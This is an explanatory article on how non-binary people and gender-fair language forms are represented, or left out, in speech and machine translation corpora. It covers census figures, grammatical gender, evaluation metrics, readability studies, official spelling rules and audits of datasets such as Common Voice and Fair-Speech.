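# Non-binary gender in speech and machine translation data

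## Non-binary people, grammatical gender and the data language systems learn from

Non-binary people are people whose gender is not, or not only, man or woman. Most of the data used to build current language technology does not represent them. Speech recognition (audio in, text out), speech synthesis (text in, a voice out) and machine translation all learn from corpora, which are large collections of recordings or sentences. In most corpora, every speaker is listed as male or female, and every teacher in an Italian translation is a *maestro* or a *maestra*. Non-binary people are missing from recordings because of who took part and how they were labelled. They are missing from translations because many languages have no established form for a person who is neither a man nor a woman, and translators have rarely used the less established ones. Speech translation, which turns spoken English into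 written Italian, for example, has both problems.

### Sex, gender and perceived gender

Sex refers to biological attributes such as chromosomes and genitals. Officials record it at birth, usually from the baby's appearance, so forms now often ask for "sex assigned at birth". Statistics Canada's *Filling the gaps* (2022) defines gender as "an individual's personal and social identity as a man, woman or non-binary person". Gender identity is a person's internal sense of their gender. Cisgender people are men and women whose gender matches their sex at birth, and transgender people are men and women whose gender does not. The agency's "non-binary" category also includes people who call themselves agender, fluid, queer or Two-Spirit (a term specific to some Indigenous peoples of North America).

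Perceived gender is the gender that a listener or a classifier assigns to a voice, and it may differ from the speaker's own. The main physical reason, according to Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) in *Beyond the Binary*, is that people who have gone through a testosterone puberty tend to have longer and thicker vocal cords, which produce lower frequencies. This group includes most cisgender men, but also some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) note in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that pitch, resonance, voice quality and speech rate all vary with gender, partly for biological reasons and partly because people pick up ways of talking from those around them.

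Guessing a speaker's gender from their voice will often give the right answer, since most people are cisgender. But a classifier with only male and female as outputs is always wrong about non-binary speakers, however clear the recording. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the only way to know someone's gender is to ask them.

Speech researchers have mostly not distinguished between sex, gender and perceived gender. Sanchez and colleagues read 107 papers on speech and sex or gender, published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a large annual speech conference. Of these, 79 defined neither word, 86 did not distinguish sex from gender, and 88 did not mention perceived gender. So when a speech paper reports results "by gender", the label may be the speaker's own answer or someone else's guess.

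### How many people

Canada was the first country to publish a count of non-binary people from a national census. Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (2022) reports that 41,355 of the nearly 30.5 million people aged 15 and over in private households in May 2021 were non-binary, or 0.14%. Among people aged 15 to 34, the share was 0.34%.

Statistics Canada's *Age, Sex at Birth and Gender Reference Guide* (2022) gives the wording of the two questions the form asked about each member of the household. "What was this person's sex at birth?" allowed the answers male and female. "What is this person's gender?" allowed male, female or a written answer, and staff then sorted the written answers into man, woman, non-binary person or invalid. One person could answer for the others, giving the gender they thought each would choose, so people who had not told their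 family their gender may have been undercounted.

The census of England and Wales in the same year counted 30,000 non-binary people, or 0.06% of those aged 16 and over, less than half the Canadian share, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Gender identity, England and Wales* (2023). Its question was voluntary and indirect: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" Anyone who ticked "No" was given a write-in box with no examples, and 118,000 of them left it blank. The coding was also narrower than Canada's, since people who wrote a term other than "non-binary" for a gender that was neither man nor woman were counted in a separate category.

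Scotland's census a year later asked people whether they considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and gave "non-binary" as an example answer. The share there was 0.20%. The Office for National Statistics (2025) thinks the printed example probably explains part of the difference, and advises against using the England and Wales figure to estimate how many people are non-binary.

Question design is still changing. For the May 2026 census, Canada put the gender question before the one on sex at birth and changed the gender options for adults from "male" and "female" to "man" and "woman", after repeated complaints about the use of biological words for gender (Statistics Canada, *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population*, 2025).

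All of these shares are small. At the Canadian rate, a speech corpus of 1,000 people drawn at random from the population would contain one or two non-binary people. Because such small numbers can also compromise confidentiality, Statistics Canada distributes non-binary people between two categories, "men+" and "women+", in tables for small areas. Those tables therefore show only two gender categories, even though the census was designed to record more.

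### How languages mark gender

Languages differ in how often speakers must mark a person as masculine or feminine. Lardelli and Gromann, in *Translating non-binary coming-out reports*, use a common three-way division. Genderless languages such as Hungarian hardly mark a person's gender outside words for relatives. English is a notional gender language. It marks gender in pronouns (*he*, *she*) and a few nouns (*waitress*), and speakers can use singular *they* to avoid marking it. Italian, German, French and Spanish are grammatical gender languages, in which every noun belongs to a class and the words that go with it, such as articles and adjectives, change form to match. The class is unrelated to human gender when the noun refers to an object such as a table, but when it refers to a person, the class usually follows that person's gender, and the choice is masculine or feminine.

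The English sentence "I have never been there" is the same whoever says it, but in Italian a woman says *Non ci sono mai stata* and a man says *Non ci sono mai stato*. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in machine translation, explains the grammar. Italian often drops the subject pronoun, so the sentence has no word for "I". The past tense of this verb uses the auxiliary *essere* ("to be"), and after *essere* the participle agrees with the subject. Standard Italian has no third ending, so a non-binary speaker has to choose one of the two, rephrase the sentence or depart from standard grammar. A translator who doesn't know who the speaker is faces the same choice.

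The same sentence has only one form in Spanish (*Nunca he estado allí*) and German (*Ich bin nie dort gewesen*), because the participle doesn't change with the speaker's gender. In French, *Je n'y suis jamais allé* gains a final *-e* when a woman writes it, but the two versions sound identical. Spanish and German require a choice of gender in other sentences. "I am tired" is *Estoy cansada* or *Estoy cansado* in Spanish, and "I am a teacher" is *Ich bin Lehrerin* or *Ich bin Lehrer* in German. So the number of gendered words in a translation depends on the language pair and on what people are talking about.

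In the traditional grammar of these languages, the masculine stands for everyone when gender is unknown or mixed. *ConGA* rejects this convention and instructs annotators to mark such forms as masculine.

### Ways round the binary

Gender-fair language is wording that avoids gender or visibly includes all genders. The simplest method is to reword a sentence using existing words. In Italian, "I have never been there" can become *Non ho mai visitato quel posto* ("I have never visited that place"), which uses the auxiliary *avere* ("to have"), so the participle doesn't agree with the speaker. Another common device is the noun *persona* ("person"), which is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, so feminine words that agree with it don't indicate the person's gender.

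The other methods change the language itself. A neopronoun is a newly coined pronoun. A neomorpheme is a new ending or symbol that replaces a masculine or feminine ending, as in the Italian *Non ci sono mai statə*, with the letter schwa, or *stat\**, with an asterisk. The German gender star instead goes between the stem and the feminine ending to include everyone, as in *Leser\*innen* ("readers").

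| | Italian | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | persone amiche ("people who are friends") | Studierende ("those studying") | le corps enseignant ("the teaching staff") | cada estudiante ("each student") |
| Neopronoun | ləi | xier | iel | elle |
| New ending | maestrə (teacher) | Studentens (student) | lecteurice (reader) | niñe (child) |
| Symbol, or letter used as one | maestr\* | Student\*in | étudiant·e | niñx |

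Each cell shows one of several options. Lardelli and Gromann list eleven gender-fair pronouns for German alone, and some German proposals add a fourth gender with its own articles and case endings. German speakers pronounce the star as a brief pause. The Italian asterisk has no pronunciation and does not distinguish singular from plural, which helps to explain the growing popularity of the schwa, a vowel people can say. Which forms non-binary people prefer is a separate question, but in a survey of 132 non-binary and gender-diverse Spanish speakers, respondents widely recognised and used *elle*, *-e* and *-x* (George, Carter and Langevin, 2025, *Gender-Neutral Language Practices by Nonbinary and Gender-Diverse Spanish-Speakers*).

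*Direct and Indirect Non-binary Language in English to Spanish Translation*, by the linguist and translator Ártemis López, divides these methods into two kinds, a distinction that matters for translation. Indirect non-binary language removes all gender marks, while direct non-binary language uses new words, pronouns and endings. For example, *Cada estudiante es inteligente* ("each student is intelligent") is indirect, and *Todes les niñes son listes* ("all children are smart") is direct. López regards the indirect kind as sometimes safer but hard to detect, and the direct kind as visible but open to misunderstanding.

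Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, describe two further practical limits of the indirect approach. First, it can make sentences long. The most careful neutral version of their Italian for "I like being surrounded by my friends" says that I like that there are people present whom I consider my friends. Second, some words, such as "parent", arguably cannot be neutralised in Italian. With asterisks, the friends sentence keeps its ordinary structure: *Mi piace essere circondat\* da\* mie\* amic\**.

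López's count of lines about Syd, a non-binary character in the American sitcom *One Day at a Time*, gives an idea of what translators do in practice. The Latin American subtitles made Syd feminine in 13 lines, left gender unmarked in 11, used a plural in 7 and never used direct forms. The dubbing for Spain used direct forms in 19 lines, left gender unmarked in 13 and made Syd feminine in one. Both versions translated the same English into more or less the same language, so the differences came from the translators' choices.

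Lardelli and Gromann collected online articles about the singer Demi Lovato coming out as non-binary, and found misgendering (gendered forms that are not the person's own) in 20 of 41 German articles and 34 of 48 Italian ones. Language systems are commonly trained on web text of this kind, so they could learn to misgender people even from journalists writing about someone's non-binary identity.

### What corpora contain, and what researchers do with them

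A speech corpus holds recordings, their transcripts, and usually some facts about each speaker, such as an identifier, an age band and a gender label. Sanchez and colleagues describe three origins for that label: the speaker's own answer, a human annotator's judgement, or the output of an automatic classifier. Only the speaker's own answer records gender, while the other two record perceived gender, even if the column is headed "gender". LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of read audiobooks, has only male and female labels. Common Voice, for which volunteers donate recordings, offered the same two in its 2021 English release and had added "transgender" and "non-binary" by early 2024, although few donors have chosen either. Because the list allows only one answer, a trans woman has to choose between "transgender" and "female", even though both are true.

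Developers split a corpus into training data and test data, or use a separate corpus for each. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers until its output comes close to the human transcripts in the training data. Researchers then run it on the test data, which was not used in training, to measure how well the training worked. The program may work less well for a group missing from the training data, but researchers cannot tell whether it does unless the test data includes that group and labels it.

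For speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate, or WER: the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says "my partner said they have never been there" and the transcript reads "my partner said he has never been". Two words have changed and one has gone:

WER = (2 substitutions + 1 deletion + 0 insertions) / 8 words = 37.5%

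Researchers compare groups by computing this figure separately for the speakers under each label, so a corpus with two labels allows only one comparison. The measure also weights all errors equally, so turning "they" into "he" counts the same as turning "have" into "has".

Machine translation systems learn from parallel corpora, which pair each sentence with a human translation. Speech translation corpora also include the audio. In training, the system learns to imitate the human translations. In testing, researchers score its output against a human translation, called the reference translation. If the reference is *Non ci sono mai stato* and a system produces *statə*, a word-by-word comparison counts *statə* as an error.

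Conti and colleagues used both kinds of data in one study of systems trained on MuST-C, a corpus of recorded talks with translations. For the gendered words they studied, the masculine form made up on average 68% to 72% of occurrences in the training data. They tested the systems on MuST-SHE, a smaller set drawn from the same talks, in which annotators had paired the correct form of each gendered word with a wrong one, such as *diventata* and *diventato* for "become". When the better system produced one of the two forms for a word about the speaker, the form was correct for 77% to 81% of feminine words and 91% to 94% of masculine ones, depending on the language. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that this binary set-up cannot cover gender non-conforming speakers.

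A speech translation system can infer a speaker's gender partly from their voice, and the design of the MuST-SHE test set encourages this. *Gender in Danger* (2020), which introduced the test set, separates sentences whose words reveal the gender (*she*, *mom*) from sentences like "I am a teacher", where it treats the speaker's gender as recoverable from the audio. According to Sanchez and colleagues, the audio conveys perceived gender, which mostly matches the speaker's gender if they are cisgender. For a non-binary speaker, the system uses the sound of their voice to choose between masculine and feminine endings, both of which are wrong.

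Scoring against a pair of forms also misses translations that avoid choosing between them. Researchers using MuST-SHE report coverage, the share of annotated words a system produces in either form, and gender accuracy, the share of those in the right form. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) manually examined outputs that fell outside coverage. Only about a third were bad translations. Many of the rest used a suitable synonym or a construction with no gendered ending, which a non-binary speaker might want. The accuracy score gave no credit for either.

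The remedy is to write more reference translations. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) presents a test set with several neutral translations beside each gendered one. For "Pensioners are in favour", the gendered Spanish is *Los pensionistas están a favor*, where only the article is masculine. One neutral version opens with *Hay pensionistas que* ("there are pensioners who"), which needs no article, and another with *Las personas pensionistas*. For direct language, Piergentili and colleagues took an existing English–Italian test set with masculine and feminine references and added a third, with a placeholder wherever a word marks gender. Testers can fill the placeholders with the asterisk, the schwa or an ending proposed later.

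## Arguments for covering non-binary speakers and forms, and the objections

Extra reference translations and recordings of speakers missing from most corpora cost money. The usual reason for paying is that systems with only two genders harm people. Two other reasons are more technical. Researchers can't measure how a system treats a group that is missing from their test data, and many methods for correcting gender can produce only masculine or feminine forms.

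### Harm

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) describes two main harms, misgendering and erasure. A system misgenders people when it lacks information about them and falls back on "he" or "she". A web form that offers only "male" and "female" makes non-binary users misgender themselves. Erasure means denying or obscuring that non-binary people exist. One example is Genderify, a service that guessed whether someone was male or female from a name, email address or username, with no other option.

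Fairness researchers also distinguish allocational from representational harm. Allocational harm is worse service or a lost opportunity, such as a refused visa. Representational harm is a demeaning or false portrayal of a group, and it counts as harm even if nobody gets worse service or loses an opportunity. One mistranslation can cause both. If a system uses masculine endings throughout a non-binary patient's messages, it describes the patient as a man, and a doctor who relies on the translation might not ask about pregnancy before prescribing a drug.

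The medical example comes from a survey that Dev and colleagues ran among 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. Respondents tried three kinds of software: one that finds names in a text, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and Google Translate. Seventeen could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people from translation, and 16 could for each of the other two. Sixty-five percent of those who rated the representational harm from translation gave it 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 53% for the pronoun software and 24% for the name finder. The figures for allocational harm were closer, at 53%, 50% and 38% in the same order.

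Some answers described real output. One respondent reported that, in a French sentence about a woman marrying another woman, Google Translate turned *sa femme* (here "her wife") into "his wife". Others said that the gender-neutral pronouns *hen* (Swedish) and *hän* (Finnish) often came out as "him" or "her". The medical and visa cases were hypothetical, because the questions asked what could go wrong. All but two of the respondents were white, and most lived in North America or Western Europe. So the survey is good evidence that translation misgenders people and that some of them mind, but it can't show how often people lose visas or get the wrong treatment as a result.

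Dev and colleagues also suggest that erasure reinforces itself. Systems learn from text in which non-binary people hardly appear and then produce more text like it. That text influences writers, and later systems learn from what they write. The evidence for the first step is solid. In a 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, "he" occurred over 15 million times and "xe" about 4,500 times, mostly as the name of an organisation called Xe. BERT, a language model in wide use at the time, was tested on filling in a missing pronoun after a clue such as "their appointment". It predicted "they" 52% of the time, compared with 86% for "he" after "his", and it never predicted "xe" after "xir". Today's models are far more capable, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. The later steps, in which machine-written text influences writers and then later systems, are a hypothesis.

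### Measurement

Suppose a translation system gets 90% of masculine forms right and 90% of feminine forms right. The gap between men and women is zero, so a standard fairness test finds no bias. Now suppose that 1% of users want neither form. The system has nothing else to offer, so it misgenders them every time:

overall accuracy = 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 0% = 89.1%

Total failure for one group has lowered the overall score by less than one percentage point. A developer could make up the difference by raising everyone else's accuracy from 90% to 90.9%, with no change for the 1%. If the test data includes nobody from that group, the score stays at 90%.

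"Every time" is the worst case, because some non-binary people use "he" or "she". Among Dev's respondents, 84% used "they", 26% "she" and 16% "he", and nearly a third used more than one set of pronouns. If some of the 1% accept a masculine or feminine form, overall accuracy is between 89.1% and 90%, and the gap between men and women is still zero.

Most existing tests do not cover non-binary gender. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, found that 72 studies (68%) represented gender only as male or female and 18 (17%) considered non-binary identities. Some researchers who adapted an English test to another language removed the items with gender-neutral pronouns. In machine translation, the WinoMT test set codes gender as binary. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), which uses WinoMT, acknowledges that the field has no broadly adopted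 way to evaluate non-binary gender bias. Conti and colleagues note that speech translation has no test set with non-binary alternatives comparable to the binary annotations in MuST-SHE.

A small test set can show that a system never produces a suitable form for non-binary people, but not that it serves them slightly worse than others. A system that was right 90% of the time would have only a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting three independent cases wrong in a row, so very few people are needed to detect total failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 90% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs nearly 700 independent cases in each group. Many words from one speaker don't count as independent cases.

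### Two-valued labels

Many methods for correcting gender give the system a label, such as a speaker gender tag, along with the sentence. The output can be written as a function f(x, g) of the sentence x and the label g. If g can only be M or F, each sentence has at most two possible translations, f(x, M) and f(x, F). More training data doesn't help, because the user has no third value to choose. A system that first classifies the speaker's voice as male or female has the same limit.

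Such a system could still produce neutral wording. It might translate "I have never been there" as *Non ho mai visitato quel posto* whichever label it receives. But the label would then have no effect, and a speaker who wants *statə* would have no way to ask for it.

Adding a third gender value is only a partial fix. The system also needs training examples with that value, and the value needs a clear definition. One of Dev's respondents objected to treating "non-binary" as a single third gender. A German speaker who uses *xier* and one who prefers no pronoun would share the label but need different translations. Letting users specify the forms they want would be more precise, and Conti and colleagues mention user-specified pronouns as one option. Storing either a gender label or a user's chosen forms can also expose someone who isn't out.

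Researchers have a reason for keeping two labels. Conti and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the audio led a system to produce a feminine ending rather than a masculine one. Their method requires pairs of alternatives to compare, which existing test sets supply. This is a fair reason to use only two labels in a single experiment, but not in a translation service.

### Does neutral wording already include everyone?

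Some people accept that the data should cover non-binary people but see no need for new pronouns or endings, since neutral wording misgenders nobody and uses only existing words. Developers would still need new data for this approach, because most reference translations use masculine or feminine forms.

People also disagree about which forms are neutral. German officials often recommend pair forms such as *Schülerinnen und Schüler* ("female pupils and male pupils"). In a legal opinion for an association of university equality officers, the legal scholar Ulrike Lembke points out that German law has recognised four gender entries (male, female, "diverse" and left open), while a pair form names only two. Lembke (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung*, concludes that a pair form cannot address everyone.

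Wording that is really neutral creates a different problem, because it can leave out the person's pronoun. The English sentence "Xe is a teacher" can become *Insegna* in Italian, literally "teaches", with no pronoun and no gendered ending. Nobody is misgendered, but an Italian reader can't tell that this person uses a neopronoun. That hardly matters in an instruction manual, but it might be the point of the sentence in an interview with a non-binary person.

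Neutral words may also leave readers thinking mainly of men. Friedrich, Drößler and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of the Gender Asterisk (“Gendersternchen”) on Comprehensibility and Interest*, cite an experiment in which pair forms and new pronouns, such as Swedish *hen* and English *ze*, gave people a more balanced picture of the genders than traditional neutral terms did. New endings don't reliably solve this either. Foppolo and Durante (2026) tracked readers' eye movements on Italian sentences containing words like *maestrə*. Their preliminary results suggest that the schwa ending did little to override gender stereotypes about jobs, and that it may make readers think of women.

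Neutral wording is therefore a good default when the speaker's gender is unknown, but it is not enough when the original contains a new form or the speaker has asked for one.

### Is the group too small?

At the Canadian census rate of 0.14%, a service with 100 million users would have about 140,000 non-binary users, and it could misgender each of them many times. But a large number of affected users isn't enough to decide how to spend a budget, because the same money might help a larger group, such as women, whom speech translation systems misgender more often than men.

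Whether coverage is worth the money depends on the kind of data. Testing is cheap because a few dozen well-chosen examples can reveal total failure. Gender-neutral reference translations are useful well beyond non-binary people, because translators often don't know the gender of the person in a sentence. Voice data is the expensive part. At Canada's rate of non-binary people, random recruitment would take about 500,000 people to find the 700 non-binary speakers needed for a precise comparison, so researchers who want that many have to recruit them directly.

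### No agreed forms

Many of the forms are unsettled. Michel, Pozniak and Colonna (2025), in *Reading new morpho-syntactic forms*, report that French forms with a mid-dot have become quite frequent since 2017 but still vary. Writers use both *étudiant·e·s* and the newer *étudiant·es* for "students".

For speech recognition this objection has little force. The speaker has already chosen the word, and the correct transcript of "xe" is "xe", whatever anyone else prefers. In translation the system has to choose the form, so disagreement causes real difficulty. Training examples are split among several competing forms, each rare, and a form that is popular now may fall out of use. Test sets can accept several answers or leave a placeholder for the ending, as Piergentili and colleagues did for Italian. A system in public use needs a setting that lets users pick a form, with neutral wording as the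 fallback.

### Official spelling rules

The Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, the spelling council of the German-speaking countries and regions, is the authority on German spelling. Its rules apply to schools and public administration, including the courts. In July 2023 it declined to recommend that the official rules include the gender star, underscore or colon inside words. *Beschluss des Rats für deutsche Rechtschreibung vom 14.07.2023* (2023) instead contains a new passage on special characters, a class that includes § and %. Some newspapers reported a continued ban and others a half-recognition. Lobin (2023), a council member, corrects both accounts in *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat*, explaining that the council voted unanimously to put gender signs in this class.

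The council (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung) explained its position that December in *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2023). It said gender-fair texts should be accurate, readable, suitable for reading aloud and legally unambiguous, and should not make German harder to learn. As far as possible, they should also be automatically translatable into other languages, which matters in multilingual places such as Switzerland and South Tyrol. Under this last criterion, how well translation software handles a spelling counts for or against it. If software mistranslates the gender star because its training data rarely contains it, better data would remove part of the objection. The council said usage was still changing and promised to keep monitoring it.

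The rules only leave these signs out, but several governments have banned them. According to Lembke, Bavaria prohibits the star, colon, underscore and mid-dot inside words in public authorities, schools and universities. Its 2024 drafting guidelines tell officials to address every gender equally, for instance with pair forms or neutral wording, and allow the generic masculine where it matches everyday usage. Schleswig-Holstein has told teachers since 2021 to mark such signs as errors. By contrast, seven states, including Berlin and Lower Saxony, expressly allowed the signs in schools at the end of 2023. Lembke argues that the bans are unconstitutional and knows of no one who has been punished under them.

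The federal government has moved in the same direction as Bavaria. Lembke lists bans at the finance ministry in 2024 and at the education ministry and the culture commissioner's office in 2025. The Foreign Office gave up gender spellings in July 2026, according to kath.net's *Deutsches Auswärtiges Amt verzichtet auf Genderschreibweise* (2026). Life.ru's *МИД Германии запретил гендерные звёздочки в материалах Института Гёте* (2026) cites a November report in the newspaper *Die Welt* that a new agreement with the Foreign Office requires the Goethe-Institut, which teaches German abroad, to drop the gender star from official communications and teaching materials.

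The French government bans mid-dot forms in its own documents, as Michel and colleagues note. In October 2023 the Senate's culture committee went further and adopted a bill against inclusive writing. According to CNRS Le Journal's *L’écriture inclusive par-delà le point médian*, the committee argued that people can't read such spellings aloud, which hampers reading, pronunciation and learning, and that inclusive writing threatens the French language. Girard et al., who studied the question with eye-tracking, report that the Académie française, the national language academy, has also argued that the forms are hard to read.

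All these rules concern how officials and teachers write, so they don't affect who speaks in a speech corpus. The German bans also allow neutral wording. But the rules do mean that a single translation won't suit every customer. A translation for a Bavarian ministry has to avoid the gender star, while one for a Berlin school may use it.

### Do new spellings hamper readers?

Politicians often cite readability as the reason for a ban. In July 2026 a speaker for the conservative ÖVP told Austria's parliament, the Nationalrat (2026), that signs inside words make texts harder to read and understand, especially in education. This is plausible, since people generally find long and unfamiliar words harder to process. Experiments give it some support, but only for certain forms.

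Friedrich and colleagues asked German readers to rate how comprehensible a text was, written either in the masculine or with gender stars. In the first experiment, the text was the rules of a board game, and nearly all the altered words were plurals such as *Spieler\*innen* ("players"). Readers rated the starred version slightly easier to understand. The second text explained a contact sport and contained many singulars such as *der\*die Spieler\*in* ("the player"), where the article also needs a star. Readers rated the starred version clearly harder. Pabst and Kollmayer (2023), in *How to make a difference*, repeated the test using travel tips for Mallorca and adults with and without a university background. They found no significant effect in either group.

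| Experiment | Readers | Words altered | Masculine text | Text with stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues, board game | 159 | 20 (3 singular) | 3.25 | 3.63 |
| Friedrich and colleagues, contact sport | 127 | 48 (31 singular) | 3.98 | 3.46 |
| Pabst and Kollmayer, travel tips | 163 | 10 | 4.38 | 4.35 |

The scores are average ratings from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning easier to understand. Friedrich and colleagues suspect the singular forms are the cause, but they can't be sure because their two texts also differed in topic and in the number of stars. If they are right, the finding is a particular problem for non-binary people, because a sentence about one non-binary person needs the singular, while plurals usually refer to mixed groups. The researchers had also replaced every masculine form mechanically, to provoke as much difficulty as possible, whereas a good translator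 would reword some of them. Only two of the 449 readers in the three experiments gave their gender as "diverse", so the results provide almost no evidence of how non-binary people find these texts.

French researchers have measured reading more directly, by tracking eye movements. In an experiment with 39 readers, Michel and colleagues found no robust difference between *étudiant·e·s* and the feminine *étudiantes*. *Comédien·ne·s* ("actors") took longer to read than its feminine counterpart, perhaps because the added ending changes the sound of the vowel before it. *Auteur·rice·s* ("authors"), which is easy to pronounce as one word, slowed readers only briefly. Michel and colleagues compared the new forms with feminine ones because these are closer to them in length and frequency than masculine forms are. This isolates the effect of the dot, but a reader used to the masculine may notice a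 bigger change.

Tibblin et al. (2026), in *Recognized but harder to integrate*, found that mid-dot forms had no effect on the earliest stage of reading but took more effort later, when readers fit a word into the sentence. This extra effort fell as people read more of these forms. Feminine and masculine forms written out in full took no extra effort to read, but they refer only to women and men.

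Fondazione LIA's *Is inclusive language accessible in Romance languages* reports tests in which screen readers skipped the Italian schwa or read it wrongly. Apple's mobile software read out the letter's name, "schwa", in the middle of the word. A blind reader can't get used to an ending that the software never pronounces. Developers could fix this with a pronunciation rule or recordings of people saying words such as *maestrə*.

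## What audits of speech corpora found

Researchers audit a speech corpus by checking which gender labels it has, who chose them and how many speakers fall under each. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audits eight English corpora. Six are used for speech technology. The team chose these six because they include varied accents or are used to test fairness, so they should be more likely than other general corpora to include non-binary speakers. Speech scientists built the other two, MAGES and the Palette of Transmasculine Voices, with queer speakers.

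The team also checked how each corpus's makers found speakers, whether they reported an ethics review, and what the licence allows. The percentages in the table come from the audit, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

| Corpus | Speakers | Recruitment | Gender labels | Trans and non-binary speakers | Permitted use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | paid | five options | 1.44% (about 80) | testing |
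| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | open online call | four options | 0 | training, testing |
| EdAcc | 122 | crowdsourced | own words | 0.82% (1) | training, testing |
| English Dialects | 120 | crowdsourced | male, female | 0 | training, testing |
| Fair-Speech | 593 | paid | male, female | 0 | testing |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | volunteers | male, female | 0 | training, testing |
| MAGES | 14 | word of mouth, social media | own words | 100% (14) | training, testing, on request |
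| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | social media | own words | 45% (9) | none |

EdAcc, a University of Edinburgh corpus of international accents, is the only one of the six corpora in which people could describe their gender in their own words. Its 0.82% non-binary share represents one person.

Speakers in Meta's Casual Conversations v2 could identify as cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman or non-binary. The last three groups together make up 1.44% of speakers, or about 80 people, so the number of non-binary speakers is presumably well below 80. A random sample of this size would contain about eight at the Canadian census rate. Even 80 people would be too few for a precise comparison, and the licence doesn't allow developers to train on their recordings. The first, smaller version of the corpus had the same problem. Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness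 in AI speech recognition systems* (2022) compares error rates for men and women but reports too little data on the "other" group to draw any conclusion.

English Dialects, Fair-Speech and L2-ARCTIC have only male and female labels, so an audit of those labels could not have found any non-binary speakers. Each corpus is also small enough that, at the Canadian rate, it would be expected to contain less than one non-binary person, so finding none would be unsurprising even with better labels. Common Voice is large enough for a count of zero to be surprising.

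Only EdAcc, MAGES and the Palette reported an ethics review. Sheppard and colleagues point out that companies may have reviewed their projects internally without mentioning it. They also note that the audit covers only gender identity, because speech corpora rarely record sexual orientation.

### Why Fair-Speech has no non-binary speakers

Meta recorded non-binary people for its Fair-Speech dataset and then left them out. The company paid people in the United States to record commands for a voice assistant, such as a request for a song, and asked them about their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. It wanted researchers to be able to measure whether speech recognition works equally well for different groups.

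Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) left non-binary people out of the results in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* because they did not have "a significant number of utterances" from this group and did not want to show skewed results. They don't say how many non-binary people took part. The 321 female and 272 male speakers add up to the full 593, so non-binary people's recordings are missing from the released data too.

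The statistical argument for this is that an error rate based on two or three people depends heavily on their accents and microphones. Meta also dropped participants over 65 for the same reason. But it kept 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander speakers, also small groups, and reported error rates for both.

Meta could have released the non-binary speakers' recordings without calculating an error rate for them, so that other researchers could combine them with recordings from elsewhere. A rare label makes a speaker easier to identify, which might be a good reason to withhold the recordings, but Veliche and colleagues don't mention it.

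### What happened to Common Voice's "other" speakers

Common Voice is harder to interpret, because the sources disagree about its labels and about whether any non-binary people chose them. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding Gender options on Common Voice* (2024), volunteers could originally choose male, female or other, or skip the question. Sanchez and colleagues describe version 7.0, released in 2021, as offering only male and female, which appears to be a mistake. In December 2020, a user replying to Mozilla Common Voice's *2020 End-of-Year Common Voice Dataset Release* (2020) asked why the "male" and "other" labels were missing from the new files, and "other" appears in the statistics for later releases.

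| Release | Options besides male and female | Published figures for English |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 (April 2022) | other | "other": 2% of 2,066,427 clips |
| 11.0 (September 2022) | other | "other": 2% of 2,161,670 clips |
| 17.0 (March 2024) | transgender, non-binary, don't wish to say | none found for the new labels |
| 19.0 | same | 0 for each new label, rounded to the nearest 1% of clips |
| 22.0 | same | no trans or non-binary speakers, according to the audit |
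| 25.0 (March 2026) | same | 17 non-binary and 11 transgender speakers |

The 2022 figures come from copies of Mozilla's statistics on Hugging Face (2022), a site where developers share models and data. Two percent of the clips in version 11.0 is about 43,000 recordings. This count doesn't show how many people made the recordings, since one volunteer can make thousands.

It is also unclear who the "other" speakers were. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, used the label in version 16.0 to test speech recognition, and warn that it may combine transgender people, non-binary people and others. The group had between 8 recordings (in Catalan) and 86 (in Spanish) in the test sets. A footnote in the paper gives these as numbers of records, although Sheppard and colleagues describe them as numbers of speakers, so there may have been even fewer people.

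In early 2024 Mozilla renamed the question "Sex or Gender" and replaced "other" with more specific options. It had kept the old list partly because most other datasets used it, and partly because it collects speech in places where gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence. It acknowledged that many people found the old options hurtful.

The change also replaced the old answers. Mozilla automatically changed "female" to "female/feminine" and "male" to "male/masculine". It reset "other" to "no information" because it did not want to guess why people had chosen it. Those people could log in and choose one of the new labels, but if they didn't, they could no longer be told apart from people who had never answered.

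Mozilla's caution makes sense, since "other" is not a synonym for "non-binary", but it lost a lot of information. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) has 401 English clips from people labelled non-binary and 156 from people labelled transgender. In 2022, the "other" group had roughly 80 times as many clips as these two groups combined. Mozilla could have preserved the old answer in a separate column without assigning anyone a new identity.

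Sanchez and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Common Voice had "a small percentage" of trans, non-binary and intersex donors, without giving a figure, but Sheppard and colleagues found none among the 94,911 speakers in version 22.0. Version 25.0, with about 4,800 more speakers, has 28.

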